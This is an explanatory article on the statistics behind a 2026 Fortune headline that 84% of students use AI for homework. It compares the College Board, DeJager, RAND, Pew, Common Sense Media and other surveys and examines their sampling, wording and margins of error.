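# The July 2026 Report That 84% of Students Use AI for Homework

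## The July 2026 article and its survey of 435 school staff

On July 16, 2026, the US business magazine Fortune published Brett DeJager's *84% of students use AI for homework* (2026). The headline continues, "Only 3 in 10 schools have rules for it." The two numbers come from different surveys. The 84% comes from a May 2025 survey of US high school students by the College Board, the nonprofit that runs the SAT college entrance exam. The "3 in 10" comes from a survey by DeJager, an assistant professor of psychology and education at the University of Wisconsin-Stout, who asked 435 school staff whether their district had a formal policy on AI. The article also gives error rates for AI detectors, programs that estimate whether AI wrote a text, from studies that other researchers published in 2023.

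### How the article got its headline

DeJager wrote the article for The Conversation, a site that publishes academics' writing for general readers and lets other outlets reprint it. The Gleaner, a Jamaican newspaper, reprinted it on July 13 as *Teachers worried about students cheating with AI* (2026), so the original appeared no later than that date. The South African site Stuff carried the same text. A link at the foot of the Gleaner's copy gives the original title, which begins "Teachers are worried about students cheating with AI" and continues "but my survey suggests the deeper issue is learning."

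The original title had no numbers in it. Fortune kept the text but wrote a new headline using two figures from the article, one near the top and one near the end. The new headline suggests a gap between what students do and what schools regulate, but nobody measured that gap. Measuring it would require asking about student use and rules in the same schools at roughly the same time. The College Board surveyed high school students in one month, while DeJager surveyed staff across K–12 (US schooling from kindergarten to the end of high school) over about a year.

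Fortune also changed the surveys' wording. The College Board asked about "schoolwork," which includes work done in class, but Fortune wrote "homework." DeJager asked about a formal policy at the respondent's district, but Fortune wrote about "rules" at schools. The second change is more misleading than the first.

### Homework, chatbots and who makes the rules

Generative AI is software, such as ChatGPT, that produces text, images or code in response to a written request. DeJager gives the example of an assignment to write a paragraph explaining the theme of a short story. A student working alone had to read the story, form a view of it and put that view into sentences, so a teacher could infer from the paragraph how the student had understood the story. Now the student can hand in a chatbot's answer instead. In February 2026, Fortune (2026) described the process in three steps: open the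 chatbot, paste the prompt, take the answer. Older shortcuts such as CliffsNotes study guides still took some effort, sometimes more than the assignment would have.

A chatbot also writes new text instead of copying it, so a suspicious teacher usually can't find an original. Teachers therefore use AI detectors, which can make two kinds of mistake. A false positive labels human-written text as AI-written, so an honest student faces an accusation. When a detector labels AI-written text as human-written, which is a false negative, a student gets credit for a chatbot's work. DeJager cites high rates of both.

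School districts, the local authorities that run groups of public schools, make most of the decisions about rules, and states mainly advise. The Illinois State Board of Education announced its framework a week before the Fortune headline, in *ISBE Releases Statewide Guidance on Artificial Intelligence in Schools* (2026), and presented it as support for local decisions. In Wisconsin, where most of DeJager's respondents work, the Department of Public Instruction publishes general advice in *AI Guidance for Enhancing K-12 and Library Education* and offers districts a template to adapt, the *EXAMPLE Acceptable Use and Data Privacy Policy*. The template has a published list of approved tools, a yearly review, and consequences for violations that include lost access to technology, disciplinary action, the end of a vendor's contract and, where it applies, legal referral. Altavena (2026) reviewed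 the state documents for the education news site Chalkbeat in *As students use AI to cheat, state guidelines offer teachers little help* and found that few gave teachers concrete strategies for preventing or detecting cheating.

One Wisconsin school board adopted a formal policy, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023), in November 2023 and revised it in May 2026. It endorses AI in classrooms, requires human review of every AI-driven decision, and authorizes the superintendent to support uses that fit the district's mission. Other districts in the state had no formal policy when Wisconsin Public Radio reported *How Wisconsin schools are approaching the 'Wild West' of AI*. In Monroe, an associate principal knew that some students were using chatbots for schoolwork. A respondent from Monroe would have had to answer "no" to DeJager's question, even though administrators there were already discussing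 what a policy should contain.

### What the staff answered

DeJager collected answers from spring 2025 to spring 2026. Of the 435 respondents, 303 worked in Wisconsin as teachers, administrators, IT staff, technology directors, school psychologists or counselors. The other 132 worked at schools elsewhere in the country. DeJager reports the two groups separately.

| Answer | Wisconsin (303 people) | Elsewhere in the US (132 people) |
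|---|---|---|
| Concerned about academic dishonesty and plagiarism | about 65% | 74% |
| Concerned about the difficulty of assessing learning when students use AI | 47% | 53% |
| Have noticed students relying more on AI | 29% | 40% |
| Have noticed less critical thinking or problem-solving | 19% | 33% |
| Say their district has a formal AI policy | 33% | 29% |

Some of these percentages are based on fewer people than the column headings suggest. DeJager describes the 47% as a share of those "who answered this question," so some of the 303 skipped it, and the article does not give the number who did. The same may be true of other rows.

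This self-report survey records what people believe, worry about and remember noticing, so it is well suited to finding out what worries staff but weak evidence of what is happening to students. The two rows on noticed effects come from a question about AI's impact on students' behavior, mental health or engagement. Respondents picked their answers from a list that DeJager supplied, and lists prompt people to choose things they might not have brought up themselves. Most people in both groups did not tick "reduced critical thinking or problem-solving", and those who did were reporting an impression, perhaps a good one after years in a classroom, without having tested anybody's thinking.

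The staff were not hostile to AI, and many told DeJager that they used it themselves for planning, communication, paperwork and adapting lessons to different students.

DeJager states outright that the results "are not nationally representative," a phrase that has a fairly precise meaning among pollsters. In a guide to good practice, AAPOR (2022), the American Association for Public Opinion Research, separates two ways of finding respondents. In a probability sample the researcher starts from a list covering nearly everyone in the population, such as all residential addresses, and picks from it at random. In a nonprobability sample people volunteer through an online panel, or the researcher recruits them through social media or personal networks. Only random selection lets a researcher calculate how far the sample is likely to stray from the population. With volunteers there is no such calculation,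 and a larger number of them does not help if the wrong people keep volunteering. (A survey about AI in schools might well attract staff with strong feelings about AI in schools.)

DeJager's article does not explain how the 435 school staff came to take part. It gives the dates of data collection and the number of responses from each group, which are two of the items on AAPOR's checklist for survey reports, *TI Items for Immediate Disclosure* (2026). An 800-word or 1,000-word piece for the public could reasonably leave out the rest if a fuller paper existed, but there does not seem to be one. Searches of the web, the news and preprint servers turn up no other publication of the study with more detail. The AI page of UW-Stout, DeJager's university, describes other AI research there, including a 2026 survey of employers, but does not mention this study. Until DeJager publishes more, outsiders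 cannot check the full questionnaire, the mix of jobs in each group or the number of districts involved.

### Three in ten of what?

If everyone answered the policy question, 33% of 303 is 100 people and 29% of 132 is 38. The total is 138 out of 435, or about 32%, which rounds to the headline's "3 in 10."

Pooling the groups this way gives Wisconsin 70% of the weight, though the state has less than 2% of the country's population. The 29% who said yes outside Wisconsin would be a better national estimate, but that is only 38 people.

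If both groups were random samples, which is a generous assumption, the usual margin of error would be 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share who gave an answer and n is the number of people asked. For the policy question, that is about 5 points in Wisconsin and 8 points elsewhere, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 38% in Wisconsin and from 21% to 37% elsewhere. The margin on the difference between the groups is about 9 points, so Wisconsin's 4-point lead is no evidence that its districts are ahead. The 14-point difference on critical thinking would exceed the margin of error if the samples were random.

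But nothing in the article indicates that they were, so these margins are a best case. In slides for the association's May 2026 conference, the pollster Gary Langer quotes its position that reporting a margin of sampling error for an opt-in sample "is misleading" (Langer, 2026). DeJager reports no such margin, to the article's credit.

A larger problem is that the headline treats a share of respondents as a share of schools. Suppose six of ten respondents work in one district that has a formal policy and 40 schools, and the other four work in four separate districts, each with two schools and no policy. The policy then covers 60% of respondents, 20% of districts and 83% of schools (40 of 48). A different spread of respondents could push the error the other way. DeJager's article does not give the number of districts or schools behind the 435 answers, so readers cannot convert its percentages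 into the one in Fortune's headline.

A survey can avoid this by counting each district once, as Washington, DC's state education office (OSSE) did in *The State of AI in District of Columbia LEAs* (2026). LEAs, or local education agencies, are school districts. In Washington they include the operators of charter schools, which are publicly funded but run independently. The office wrote to all 69 agencies in February 2026, received 59 responses from 39 of them, and merged multiple responses from the same agency. It found that 34% of the agencies reported written guidance or policy on student use of AI, and 45% reported it for staff use. The 34% is close to DeJager's 33%, but the similarity means little because OSSE surveyed only one city and asked a looser question that counted guidance as well as policy.

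Staff may also be wrong about whether their district has a policy. In a survey of 990 teachers, principals and district administrators by the trade publication Education Week, 60% disagreed that their district had made its AI policies clear to them (Langreo, 2025, *Schools' AI Policies Are Still Not Clear to Teachers and Students*). A counselor may not know about a policy that a technology director in the same building helped write. DeJager reports only the share who said yes, so the remaining two-thirds or so could include people who were unsure as well as people who said their district had no policy. The survey shows that about three in ten of the staff DeJager reached said their district had a formal AI policy, which is a narrower claim than the headline makes.

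### DeJager's argument about evidence of learning

DeJager's main claim is that cheating gets the attention, but the harder problem is knowing what a student understands. The policy figure is a minor point in the article.

According to the table, staff put cheating first, ahead of the difficulty of assessing learning by 18 points in Wisconsin and 21 points elsewhere. DeJager's description of learning as the "deeper" issue is a judgment about which problem underlies the other, and it needs an argument.

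DeJager argues that teachers have to infer understanding from students' work because they cannot observe it directly. DeJager concedes that this inference was never reliable, since a parent might help too much, or a student might copy from a friend or complete the work without being able to explain it later. But generative AI lets anyone produce polished work in seconds, so teachers can now learn much less from the work about the student who handed it in. DeJager thinks catching every misuse is probably impossible and focuses instead on changing assignments. A teacher who wants to know whether students can write fluently may have to watch them write, and one who wants to know whether they understood a text may have to ask them to explain or defend a reading of it. DeJager also wants each assignment to state how much AI use it allows, and points to the AI Assessment Scale, a tool for setting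 such levels.

Most of this does not depend on the survey. The survey adds that around half of the staff who responded recognize the difficulty, which is useful to know but does not show how large the difficulty is. That depends on how much of their work students hand over to AI, and staff impressions are not a reliable measure of that.

The argument applies even when no one cheats. If a student brainstorms with a chatbot with the teacher's permission, the teacher still cannot tell whose ideas are in the essay. But this worry overlaps with the worry about plagiarism, since a teacher who suspects plagiarism is also unsure what the student knows. Many respondents may have ticked both for much the same reason.

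*One big AI challenge schools aren't solving* (Ward, 2026) took up the same theme in October 2026, covering a new report which warned that AI is making student learning "invisible to teachers." If that is the problem, the formal policies in Fortune's headline would solve only part of it. Even if a district tells students exactly when they may use a chatbot, a teacher with a finished paragraph still has to find out whether the student read the story.

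## Where the 84% comes from: the College Board student survey

The other number in Fortune's headline, 84%, comes from students' own answers. The College Board published it in October 2025 in *U.S. High School Students' Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Adair, Howell et al., 2025), a research brief by four of its staff. The brief draws on seven surveys of students, parents and educators, but the 84% comes from only one of them, the High School Student Survey.

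The College Board ran that survey in January, February, March and May 2025, each time with about 600 US students in grades 9 to 12. The students did not know who was asking, which was sensible because many of them would soon take the College Board's exams and might not want to tell it about their use of AI. The survey asked "How frequently do you use generative AI tools for schoolwork?" and students could answer often, sometimes, rarely or never.

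### "Rarely" counts as use

Adair and colleagues count everyone who did not answer "never" as a user, so the 84% includes students who rarely use a chatbot. Only 52% to 61% answered "often" or "sometimes," depending on the wave.

*Variation in High School Student, Parent, and Teacher Attitudes* (Adair, Congiusta and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up brief published that December, reports that 57% of students were using AI with some regularity in May, the wave behind the headline. About 27% answered "rarely" and 16% answered "never." Out of 600 students, that is roughly 340 regular users, 160 who rarely used AI and 100 who never did. Almost a third of the students counted in the 84% therefore said they rarely used AI for homework. The 61% came from an earlier wave, so regular use did not rise steadily through the spring, even though the total was higher in May than in January.

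Students had to decide what "rarely" meant, because the College Board gave no time period. Someone who tried ChatGPT once in the fall and gave up could have answered either "rarely" or "never." Students also had to decide what counted as a generative AI tool. A separate question about tools listed ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot, but also Grammarly, which corrects writing, and Duolingo, a language-learning app. A student who lets Grammarly fix commas might or might not think of that as using generative AI. Adair and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that respondents may differ on what the technology includes and on how much use is a lot.

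### How precise the figure is

If the 600 students were a random sample, the margin of error on the 84% would be 1.96 × √(0.84 × 0.16/600), or about 3 points, which would put the true share between 81% and 87%.

The College Board also reported growth, from 79% in January to 84% in May, a rise of about 30 students in a sample of 600. Because both figures have sampling error, the margin of error on the difference is larger than on either one, at 1.96 × √(0.79 × 0.21/600 + 0.84 × 0.16/600), or about 4.4 points. The 95% interval for the rise therefore runs from roughly 1 to 9 points. Both percentages are rounded, and if the unrounded rise was nearer 4 points than 5, the interval would just reach zero. Use probably did grow, but this is weak evidence for the brief's claim of growth at "an astounding rate."

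As with DeJager's survey, the true margins of error may be wider than those, because Adair and colleagues do not explain how the College Board found the students it invited.

The data are also unweighted. Pollsters normally give more weight to respondents from groups that are underrepresented in their sample. Adair and colleagues describe their samples as "generally broadly representative" by gender, race, region, school attributes and how urban the area is, but they don't list parents' education. This matters because 66% of students with a parent who holds a graduate degree reported regular use, against 53% of those whose parents stopped at high school or earlier. If the first group made up 30% of the sample but only 15% of all students, and the second group was underrepresented by the same number of percentage points, the figure for regular use would be about 2 points too high, which is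 a tolerable error.

Weighting of that kind cannot do much about students who ignore the invitation. If students who like technology are more likely to fill in a survey, the result will be too high in every demographic group. Pew Research Center's *Tips for journalists covering polls during election season and beyond* (2024) notes that the usual margin understates a poll's error because it covers only sampling error. G. Elliott Morris' *Polling Uncertainty, Explained* compares 10,443 election polls with the results and puts the real uncertainty at about double the stated margin. Election pollsters also have to guess who will vote, so the doubling may not apply to a survey of teenagers. If it did, the true figure could be anywhere from 78% to 90%, and AI use may not have grown since January.

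One result in the December brief suggests that the four samples were not quite alike. In January, AI use was 15 points higher among boys than among girls. The gap was 5 points in February and less than 1 point in March and May. With around 300 boys and 300 girls in each wave, the measured gap would usually fall within about 8 points of the true one, so chance is unlikely to explain a drop from 15 points to almost nothing in two months. It seems more likely that the College Board reached a somewhat different mix of students each time than that teenage girls rapidly took up AI that winter. If so, the changing mix could also explain some of the rise from 79% to 84%. Adair and colleagues leave the swing unexplained and suggest that future surveys measure how often students use AI, or that researchers look at records of actual use.

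### What the students said they did with it

Students could tick any of seven uses: research and finding sources, brainstorming, explaining complex topics, editing or revising essays, learning languages, writing code, and "other." About half of the users ticked research, brainstorming or essay editing. The brief's summary and the press release, College Board's *New Research* (2025), report this as half of all high school students, but half of the 84% who use AI is about 42% of students.

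Roughly 9% of all students ticked all four of the most popular uses (those three plus explaining complex topics). Adair and colleagues think this may suggest over-reliance. It could, but a student who had tried each use once would tick the same boxes as one who could no longer write an essay without help.

ChatGPT was by far the best-known tool on the College Board's list, and in May 69% of students said they had used it for assignments or homework. The same brief includes another 69% that is easy to confuse with this one. It comes from a different College Board survey, of about 1,000 students in October 2024, which asked when AI is most helpful. In that survey, 69% chose "when I need information." *Teachers Worry AI Will Impede Students' Critical Thinking Skills* (Klein, 2025), published in Education Week, reported that 69% of teens regularly use AI to find information, but students could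 choose that answer without using AI regularly, or ever.

Some accounts also describe the 84% loosely. A post on the College Board's own blog, *High School Student Use of AI Is Surging*, describes it as "nearly all students," although about one in six had answered "never." DeJager was more careful and wrote that 84% of the high school students surveyed had used generative AI for schoolwork in 2025. Fortune's headline left out "high school," "surveyed" and the year.

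### What parents thought

The College Board also asked parents of high school students nearly the same question, surveying about 1,000 in each of five waves. In June 2024, 64% said their child used generative AI for schoolwork at least rarely, and a year later 75% did. If the samples were random, the margin of error on that 11-point rise would be about 4 points, so sampling error is a less likely explanation for it than for the students' 5-point rise.

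But it is less clear whether students' use of AI rose or parents' awareness of it did. Parents, unlike students, could answer "not sure," and the share who did fell by 5 points over the year. Some of those parents may have learned that their child was already using AI. Adair and colleagues cite a 2024 survey by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that studies children and technology, in which almost two-thirds of the parents of AI-using teenagers did not know their child used it. Nearly a quarter believed their child had never used AI. Parents' answers are therefore a poor measure of how many students use AI, and their 75% is no reason to think the students' 84% is too high.

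### Why the 84% is not a cheating rate

The seven uses on the list don't include having AI do the assignment. A student who pasted in the prompt and handed in the result would have had to tick "other" or interpret "editing or revising essays" broadly.

The published questions also don't cover whether students were allowed to use AI. Brainstorming with a chatbot can be cheating in one class and assigned work in another. Both kinds of class seem common, since about two in five administrators in another College Board survey said their school or district did not allow students to use generative AI. The 84% includes students who broke a rule and students who followed instructions, and the data cannot separate them. The share who cheated could even be higher than 84%, because students with something to hide can answer "never."

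College surveys give some idea of how much this might matter. For *Impacts of AI in Higher Education*, Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon (2026) surveyed students at Dartmouth College, graduating high school seniors and US college students more broadly. They reported far more misuse of AI by their peers than by themselves. Either they played down their own misuse or they exaggerated everyone else's, perhaps from rumor. Asking students directly whether they cheat would therefore not necessarily produce an accurate figure.

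All of the roughly 100 principals the College Board surveyed in December 2024 were at least somewhat concerned about academic integrity, while only 42% of students, Klein reports, named cheating as a downside of AI. Neither figure measures how many students cheat, since principals can worry without knowing the number and students who cheat may not see it as a downside. Asking which parts of the finished work came from a chatbot would come closer to measuring it. Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* took a step toward this by asking teens about uses in which AI does the critical thinking for them.

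### Which students and which schools

For the December brief, Adair and colleagues pooled the four waves of the student survey, about 2,400 responses, and compared groups of students. They used the stricter measure, the share who answered "often" or "sometimes."

| Group of students | Use AI for schoolwork often or sometimes |
|---|---|
| Black and Hispanic | 65% |
| Asian | 58% |
| White | 55% |
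| Parent with a graduate degree | 66% |
| Parent with a bachelor's degree | 61% |
| Parent with less than a bachelor's degree | 53% to 55% |
| Male | 58% |
| Female | 56% |

The smallest racial or ethnic group in the comparison had only 90 students, so its margin of error would be about 10 points even with random sampling. The pattern by parents' education is probably more reliable, since the College Board's separate survey of parents showed the same pattern with wider gaps.

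Black and Hispanic students reported more AI use than White or Asian students, even though in the US they are less likely to have a parent with a graduate degree. The table therefore doesn't simply show that better-off students use AI more. Adair and colleagues compare students by race and by parental education separately, without holding the other characteristic constant, so we can't tell from the data which of the two matters more.

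Regular use was 6 percentage points higher among students who reported mostly As and Bs than among those with Bs and Cs, and 4 points higher among seniors than among students in grades 10 and 11. Seniors were also about twice as likely as freshmen to have selected all four popular uses. These differences don't fit the idea that students use AI mainly because they are struggling, but they don't show that AI improves learning either. Ambitious students may try more tools, harder courses may require more essays, and some of the As may be for work that a chatbot improved.

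The comparisons between schools come from a different group, about 1,600 teachers of Advanced Placement (AP) courses, the College Board's college-level classes for high school students. Private school teachers were 20 percentage points more likely than public school teachers to say that staff and students could access AI tools on the school network. Teachers in towns and rural areas were 6 points less likely to say so than those in cities and suburbs. Adair and colleagues see signs of a new digital divide. The gap in guidance may matter more than the gap in network access, because a student with a phone can quickly get around a blocked website. Public school teachers were more than twice as likely as private school teachers to say that their school allowed AI but had no policy on it.

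### No newer student wave

The May 2025 figure was 14 months old when Fortune put it in a headline, and the College Board does not appear to have published a newer one. Its December 2025 brief reanalyzed the same student answers. Its next brief covered more than 3,000 college faculty, and the College Board's announcement of it, *Faculty Express Near-Universal Concern That Student AI Use Undermines Original Writing* (2026), repeated the 84%. In September 2026, *AP Teachers Push for Guardrails and Support as GenAI Reshapes the Classroom* (2026) announced the most recent brief, which is based on surveys and focus groups of AP teachers up to June 2026.

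Other pollsters have since published lower figures for students. Pew found that 54% of teens aged 13 to 17 had used chatbots for schoolwork, according to The Star's *More than half of teens use chatbots for schoolwork, survey finds* (2026). The research organization RAND found that 62% of middle school, high school and college students were using AI for homework in December 2025, up from 48% in May, according to eSchool News' *Student use of AI for homework rises as concerns grow* (2026). The College Board's 84% figure is also from that May.

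## Why other surveys find different levels of use

The College Board and RAND both surveyed US high school students in May 2025. The College Board found that 84% used AI for schoolwork, while RAND found that 49% used it for homework. Neither age nor survey date can explain the 35-point gap.

RAND's figure comes from its American Youth Panel, a standing group of young people whose answers RAND presents as nationally representative. RAND surveyed the panel again in December, and *More Students Use AI for Homework* (Schwartz and Diliberti, 2026) compares the two rounds. The December round had 1,214 respondents aged 12 to 29, according to MeriTalk SLG (2026), a news site on government technology. All were enrolled in middle school, high school or college.

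K-12 Dive reported that between May and December, homework use in RAND's surveys rose from 30% to 46% in middle school and from 49% to 63% in high school. *Students Are Worried That AI Will Hurt Their Critical Thinking Skills* (Prothero, 2026) gives 60% for high school in December, which is still a large rise. If both samples were random and split evenly among middle school, high school and college students, the margin of error on each change would be about 7 points. College students' use stayed fairly steady. RAND's overall figure of 62% covers everyone from 12-year-olds to people in their late twenties, so its high school figures are the ones to compare with the College Board's.

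### The surveys side by side

Two other large US surveys fall between RAND's 49% and the College Board's 84%. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports Pew's finding that 54% of teens had used chatbots for schoolwork, and Pew published its questionnaire with it. In a spring 2026 survey conducted for Common Sense Media by NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, 70% of teens said they used AI for schoolwork. The table also includes Germany's JIM 2026, an annual survey of young people's media use, as reported in EconoTimes' *German Survey Finds 92% of Teenagers Have Used AI Applications* (2026). The table puts a question's exact words in quotation marks and otherwise describes its subject.

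| Survey | Date | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| College Board | May 2025 | about 600 students in grades 9 to 12 | "How frequently do you use generative AI tools for schoolwork?" | 84%, including "rarely" |
| RAND, from K-12 Dive | May and December 2025 | high school students on a panel aged 12 to 29 (1,214 people in December) | use of AI for homework | 49%, then 63% |
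| Pew, from McClain and colleagues | September 25 to October 9, 2025 | 1,458 teens aged 13 to 17 | "Have you ever used artificial intelligence (AI) chatbots for the following?" (item: "Get help with schoolwork") | 54% |
| Common Sense Media | April 30 to May 14, 2026 | 1,017 teens aged 13 to 17 | use of AI tools for schoolwork | 70% |
| JIM 2026, from EconoTimes | May 27 to July 6, 2026 | 1,200 German speakers aged 12 to 19 | use of AI for homework or learning | 69% |

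The German figure of 69% comes from multiplying two of the survey's results: 92% of respondents had used AI, and 75% of those had used it for homework or learning.

### How the questions sort the same student

Suppose a student tried ChatGPT on one history essay last fall, disliked the result, and now uses only Grammarly to check spelling. This student might well answer "rarely" in the College Board's survey and count toward the 84%.

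Pew would probably leave the same student out. It first asked teens whether they had heard of chatbots, then whether they "ever use" one, naming ChatGPT, Copilot and Character.ai as examples. Someone who gave up on ChatGPT months ago can reasonably say no, and Pew asked only those who said yes about schoolwork. They made up 64% of all teens, and 85% of them had used a chatbot for schoolwork, which gives the published 54%.

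Common Sense Media's survey might count a teen who used only Grammarly as an AI user, because it told teens that an AI tool was any site or app that imitates human intelligence, whether it produces text, works through a problem or takes over a routine task. It found that 70% of teens used AI for schoolwork. Of those users, 68% used a general tool such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok, and 41% used a reading or writing assistant such as Grammarly. (The report's heading presents the 68% as a share of all teens, but the chart beneath it shows it is a share of users.) That means about 48% of all teens used a general chatbot for schoolwork, a little lower than Pew's 54% from the previous fall. The 16-point difference between the two headline figures is therefore weak evidence that use went up.

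In RAND's December survey, a broader question produced a higher figure among the same students. While 62% said they used AI for homework, 71% said they used at least one type of AI tool for school-related activities, according to eSchool News. The tools listed included writing helpers and homework platforms such as Chegg, which sells homework help. Overall, 60% used chatbots, and Prothero gives figures of 49% for middle school and 61% for high school.

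Counting only chatbots brings the figures from RAND, Pew and Common Sense Media much closer together, at 61% of high schoolers, 54% of teens and roughly 48% of teens. The College Board's figure is harder to reconcile with the others. Dropping the students who answered "rarely" lowers it from 84% to 57%, compared with RAND's 49% for the same month. That would explain most of the gap if such students generally told RAND that they did not use AI for homework. But the College Board also found that 69% had used ChatGPT for assignments or homework, 20 points above RAND's figure for AI of any kind. Some of those students may have tried it once and stopped. Even so, the College Board probably reached keener users than RAND did, since it did not weight its answers or explain how it found its students.

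Small changes in wording can affect survey results about AI rules as well as AI use. In a March 2026 survey by Common Sense Media and the polling firm SSRS, three-quarters of children aged 9 to 17 said their school had discussed what they could and could not use AI for (SSRS, 2026). In the NORC survey a few weeks later, only 44% of teens said a teacher had ever discussed in class when they should and should not use AI for schoolwork. Students might count an assembly or a letter home as a discussion by the school, even if no teacher raised the subject in class. The age ranges also differ, but it seems unlikely that younger children had heard so much more about AI rules than teenagers.

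### Age, date and weighting

Age differences between the samples have only a small effect. Pew surveyed 13- to 17-year-olds, including some middle schoolers, who use AI less than high schoolers do. If a fifth of Pew's sample were in middle school and the gap in use were 17 points, as RAND found in December, including the middle schoolers would lower Pew's figure by only 3 or 4 points.

The survey date matters more, at least in 2025. RAND's high school figure rose 14 points in seven months, or 2 points a month, so two equally good surveys, one taken in spring and the other in fall, could differ by 10 points. The researcher Igor Chirikov, discussing a study of AI use among college students with Kapoor of UC Berkeley, said the survey already felt like something "from a past life."

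Comparisons over time also require surveys to ask the same question. The Star compares Pew's 54% with its earlier finding that 26% of teens had used ChatGPT for schoolwork in 2024. The older question covered only ChatGPT, while the newer one covered all chatbots, so use probably did not double. A measure that counts "rarely" as use also has little room to rise once it reaches 84%, even if students use AI much more often.

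Weighting affects some surveys more than others. Common Sense Media put its follow-up questions to 665 users out of 1,017 teens, or 65%. Its published figure was 70%, so weighting apparently added about 5 points. The same comparison for Pew's survey gives 53% before weighting and 54% after.

Ipsos, the polling company that ran the survey for Pew, drew parents from a panel it recruits by random sampling and asked their permission to question a teenager. In 449 households, the parent did not give it. Those families may be stricter about technology than average, which would make the 54% somewhat high. But teenagers who know that a parent arranged the survey may also be reluctant to admit using a chatbot for homework, which would make it too low. McClain and colleagues give a margin of error of 3.3 points, which doesn't account for either problem.

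NORC took 682 of its teens from a random-sample panel and the other 335 from Prodege, a company that recruits volunteers through emails, phone alerts and web banners. People who respond to web banners presumably spend more time online than most, and NORC adjusted the volunteers' weights to reduce the bias. Its stated margin of error is 4.3 points. Pew's survey is the easiest to judge because its exact questions and full sampling method are public, and it probably provides the best single estimate of chatbot use in fall 2025.

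### Figures from Europe and from OpenAI

The German result is close to Common Sense Media's, and NORC and the JIM researchers did their interviews at about the same time of year. But "homework or learning" is a wider category than schoolwork, since it could include a teenager who learns guitar chords from a chatbot. The 92% in the news headline covers AI use for any purpose. Glöckler, Feierabend and colleagues (2026) report in *Künstliche Intelligenz* that in the 2025 wave, more than 80% of Germans aged 12 to 19 had used ChatGPT at some point. Homework and learning were the main reasons, and younger teens were more inclined to use AI for fun.

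In a survey by the Flemish Student Union in Belgium, 93% of secondary students used AI for school assignments at least occasionally, and half used it several times a week or more, according to The Brussels Times' *Most students use AI for schoolwork, study shows* (2026). The reported level of use therefore depends on how often students must use AI to be counted. The international PISA 2025 study counted weekly use and found 46% across the countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, as EconoTimes reports.

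In November 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published research by ThinkYoung, a youth think tank. EconoTimes' *OpenAI finds gap between students' AI use and school guidance* (2026) reported that 79% of the students had used AI for homework or assignments, while only 47% said someone had shown them how to use AI. If both percentages describe the same students, between 32% and 53% had used it for schoolwork without being shown how.

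OpenAI did not give the survey's dates, sample size or countries, so most of the table's columns would be blank for ThinkYoung's result. OpenAI also has an interest in the finding. It works with governments, including those of Estonia and Greece, to bring AI tools and training into education, and evidence that students already use AI without guidance supports the case for such programs. The 79% could still be accurate, and it is well within the range of the other surveys. But readers cannot tell whether it describes 13-year-olds or university students, or which countries they live in, and it should not count as confirmation of the College Board's 84%.

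### How much of the work AI does

A yes-or-no question counts a student who once asked for a definition the same as a student who hands over every assignment. Pew asked teens how much of their schoolwork they do with a chatbot's help. In response, 10% said all or most of it, 21% said some, and 23% said a little. Another 45% did not use chatbots for schoolwork. Pew's question doesn't measure how much of the work the chatbot did, because a student who asks a chatbot to check every finished answer could say "all."

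Pew found that heavy users were more common in poorer households. One in five teens in households earning less than $30,000 a year did all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help, compared with 7% in households earning $75,000 or more. The College Board, which asked how often students use AI rather than how much of their work involves it, found that regular use was highest among students whose parents had graduate degrees. Both findings could be true if better-off students often use a chatbot for small jobs while some poorer students, perhaps with nobody at home to help them, rely on it for whole assignments. Neither survey tested that explanation.

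The two surveys' results by race are consistent. About six in ten Black and Hispanic teens told Pew they had used chatbots for schoolwork, compared with about half of White teens.

### Getting an answer and cheating

Common Sense Media comes nearest to measuring what a teacher would worry about. It asked teens who use AI for schoolwork how they use it, and let them pick more than one answer:

- 25% get an answer and use it as it is
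- 31% get an answer and rewrite it to sound like them
- 35% get an answer and fix or improve it using what they know

63% of users, or about 44% of all teens, did at least one of these. About 18% of all teens use an answer unchanged. A larger share of users, 77%, got help without a direct answer, such as by brainstorming or checking finished work. When they get stuck, only 10% of all teens turn to an AI tool first, while 65% try to work it out alone or ask a person.

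The 18% figure shows that copying an answer is much less common than "using AI for schoolwork." But even this figure isn't a cheating rate, because the survey did not ask how often students copied answers or whether the work was graded, and some teachers may have allowed it.

Many students don't consider using AI for homework to be cheating. In RAND's December survey, only 45% said that using AI to get direct answers to homework was cheating. Nearly 80% said it was not cheating to use AI to understand an assignment, 72% said the same of brainstorming, and 67% of looking up facts. If a survey asked "Have you used AI to cheat?", many students who had pasted in a chatbot's answers would truthfully say no and would not be counted.

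About a third of middle and high school students told RAND that their school had a schoolwide rule on using AI for homework. The rest said that there was no rule, that it depended on the teacher, or that they didn't know. Only 9% of middle schoolers and 7% of high schoolers said their school permitted AI for homework.

Although 63% of high schoolers use AI for homework, at most about 26% could be knowingly breaking a schoolwide rule by doing so. This assumes the 7% are among the third who know of a schoolwide rule, which leaves about 26% of high schoolers who know of one that forbids or restricts AI. The true share is lower unless all of those students use AI anyway. Others may be breaking a particular teacher's rule, which RAND's figures do not cover. Uncertainty about the rules is hard on students, and Prothero reports that 64% of high schoolers worried about being accused of using AI to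 cheat.

### What students say about their classmates

Students report much more misconduct by others than by themselves. Pew asked teens how often students at their school use chatbots to cheat, and 59% said at least somewhat often, including 34% who said extremely or very often. Another 14% said rarely or never, and 15% were not sure.

Pew's 59% is the share of teens who think cheating is common, and it could be high even if few students cheat. Suppose 50 students in a school of 1,000 regularly hand in chatbot essays and everyone has heard about it. All 1,000 might tell Pew that cheating happens "somewhat often," though only 5% of them do it. Pew's scale may also have raised the figure, since three of its five frequency options contained the word "often" and it offered no option between "somewhat often" and "rarely."

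Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon asked the same students about their own AI use and their peers'. Their weighted national sample of 1,003 students at four-year colleges was drawn in September 2026 from the panel of College Pulse, a polling company. While 11% said they used AI to find answers to problem sets, 49% thought their peers did. For copying and pasting AI text with little editing, the figures were 8% and 50% (Dartmouth, 2026).

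Such gaps overstate the disagreement. If 11% of students look up problem set answers with AI, a student who says "my peers do this" may be thinking of real classmates and be right. The same problem affects a survey of 338 University of Chicago undergraduates, reported by The Hechinger Report, in which 60% said they used AI and 90% believed that the average student did. If 60% use AI, then the average student does, and the 90% are correct.

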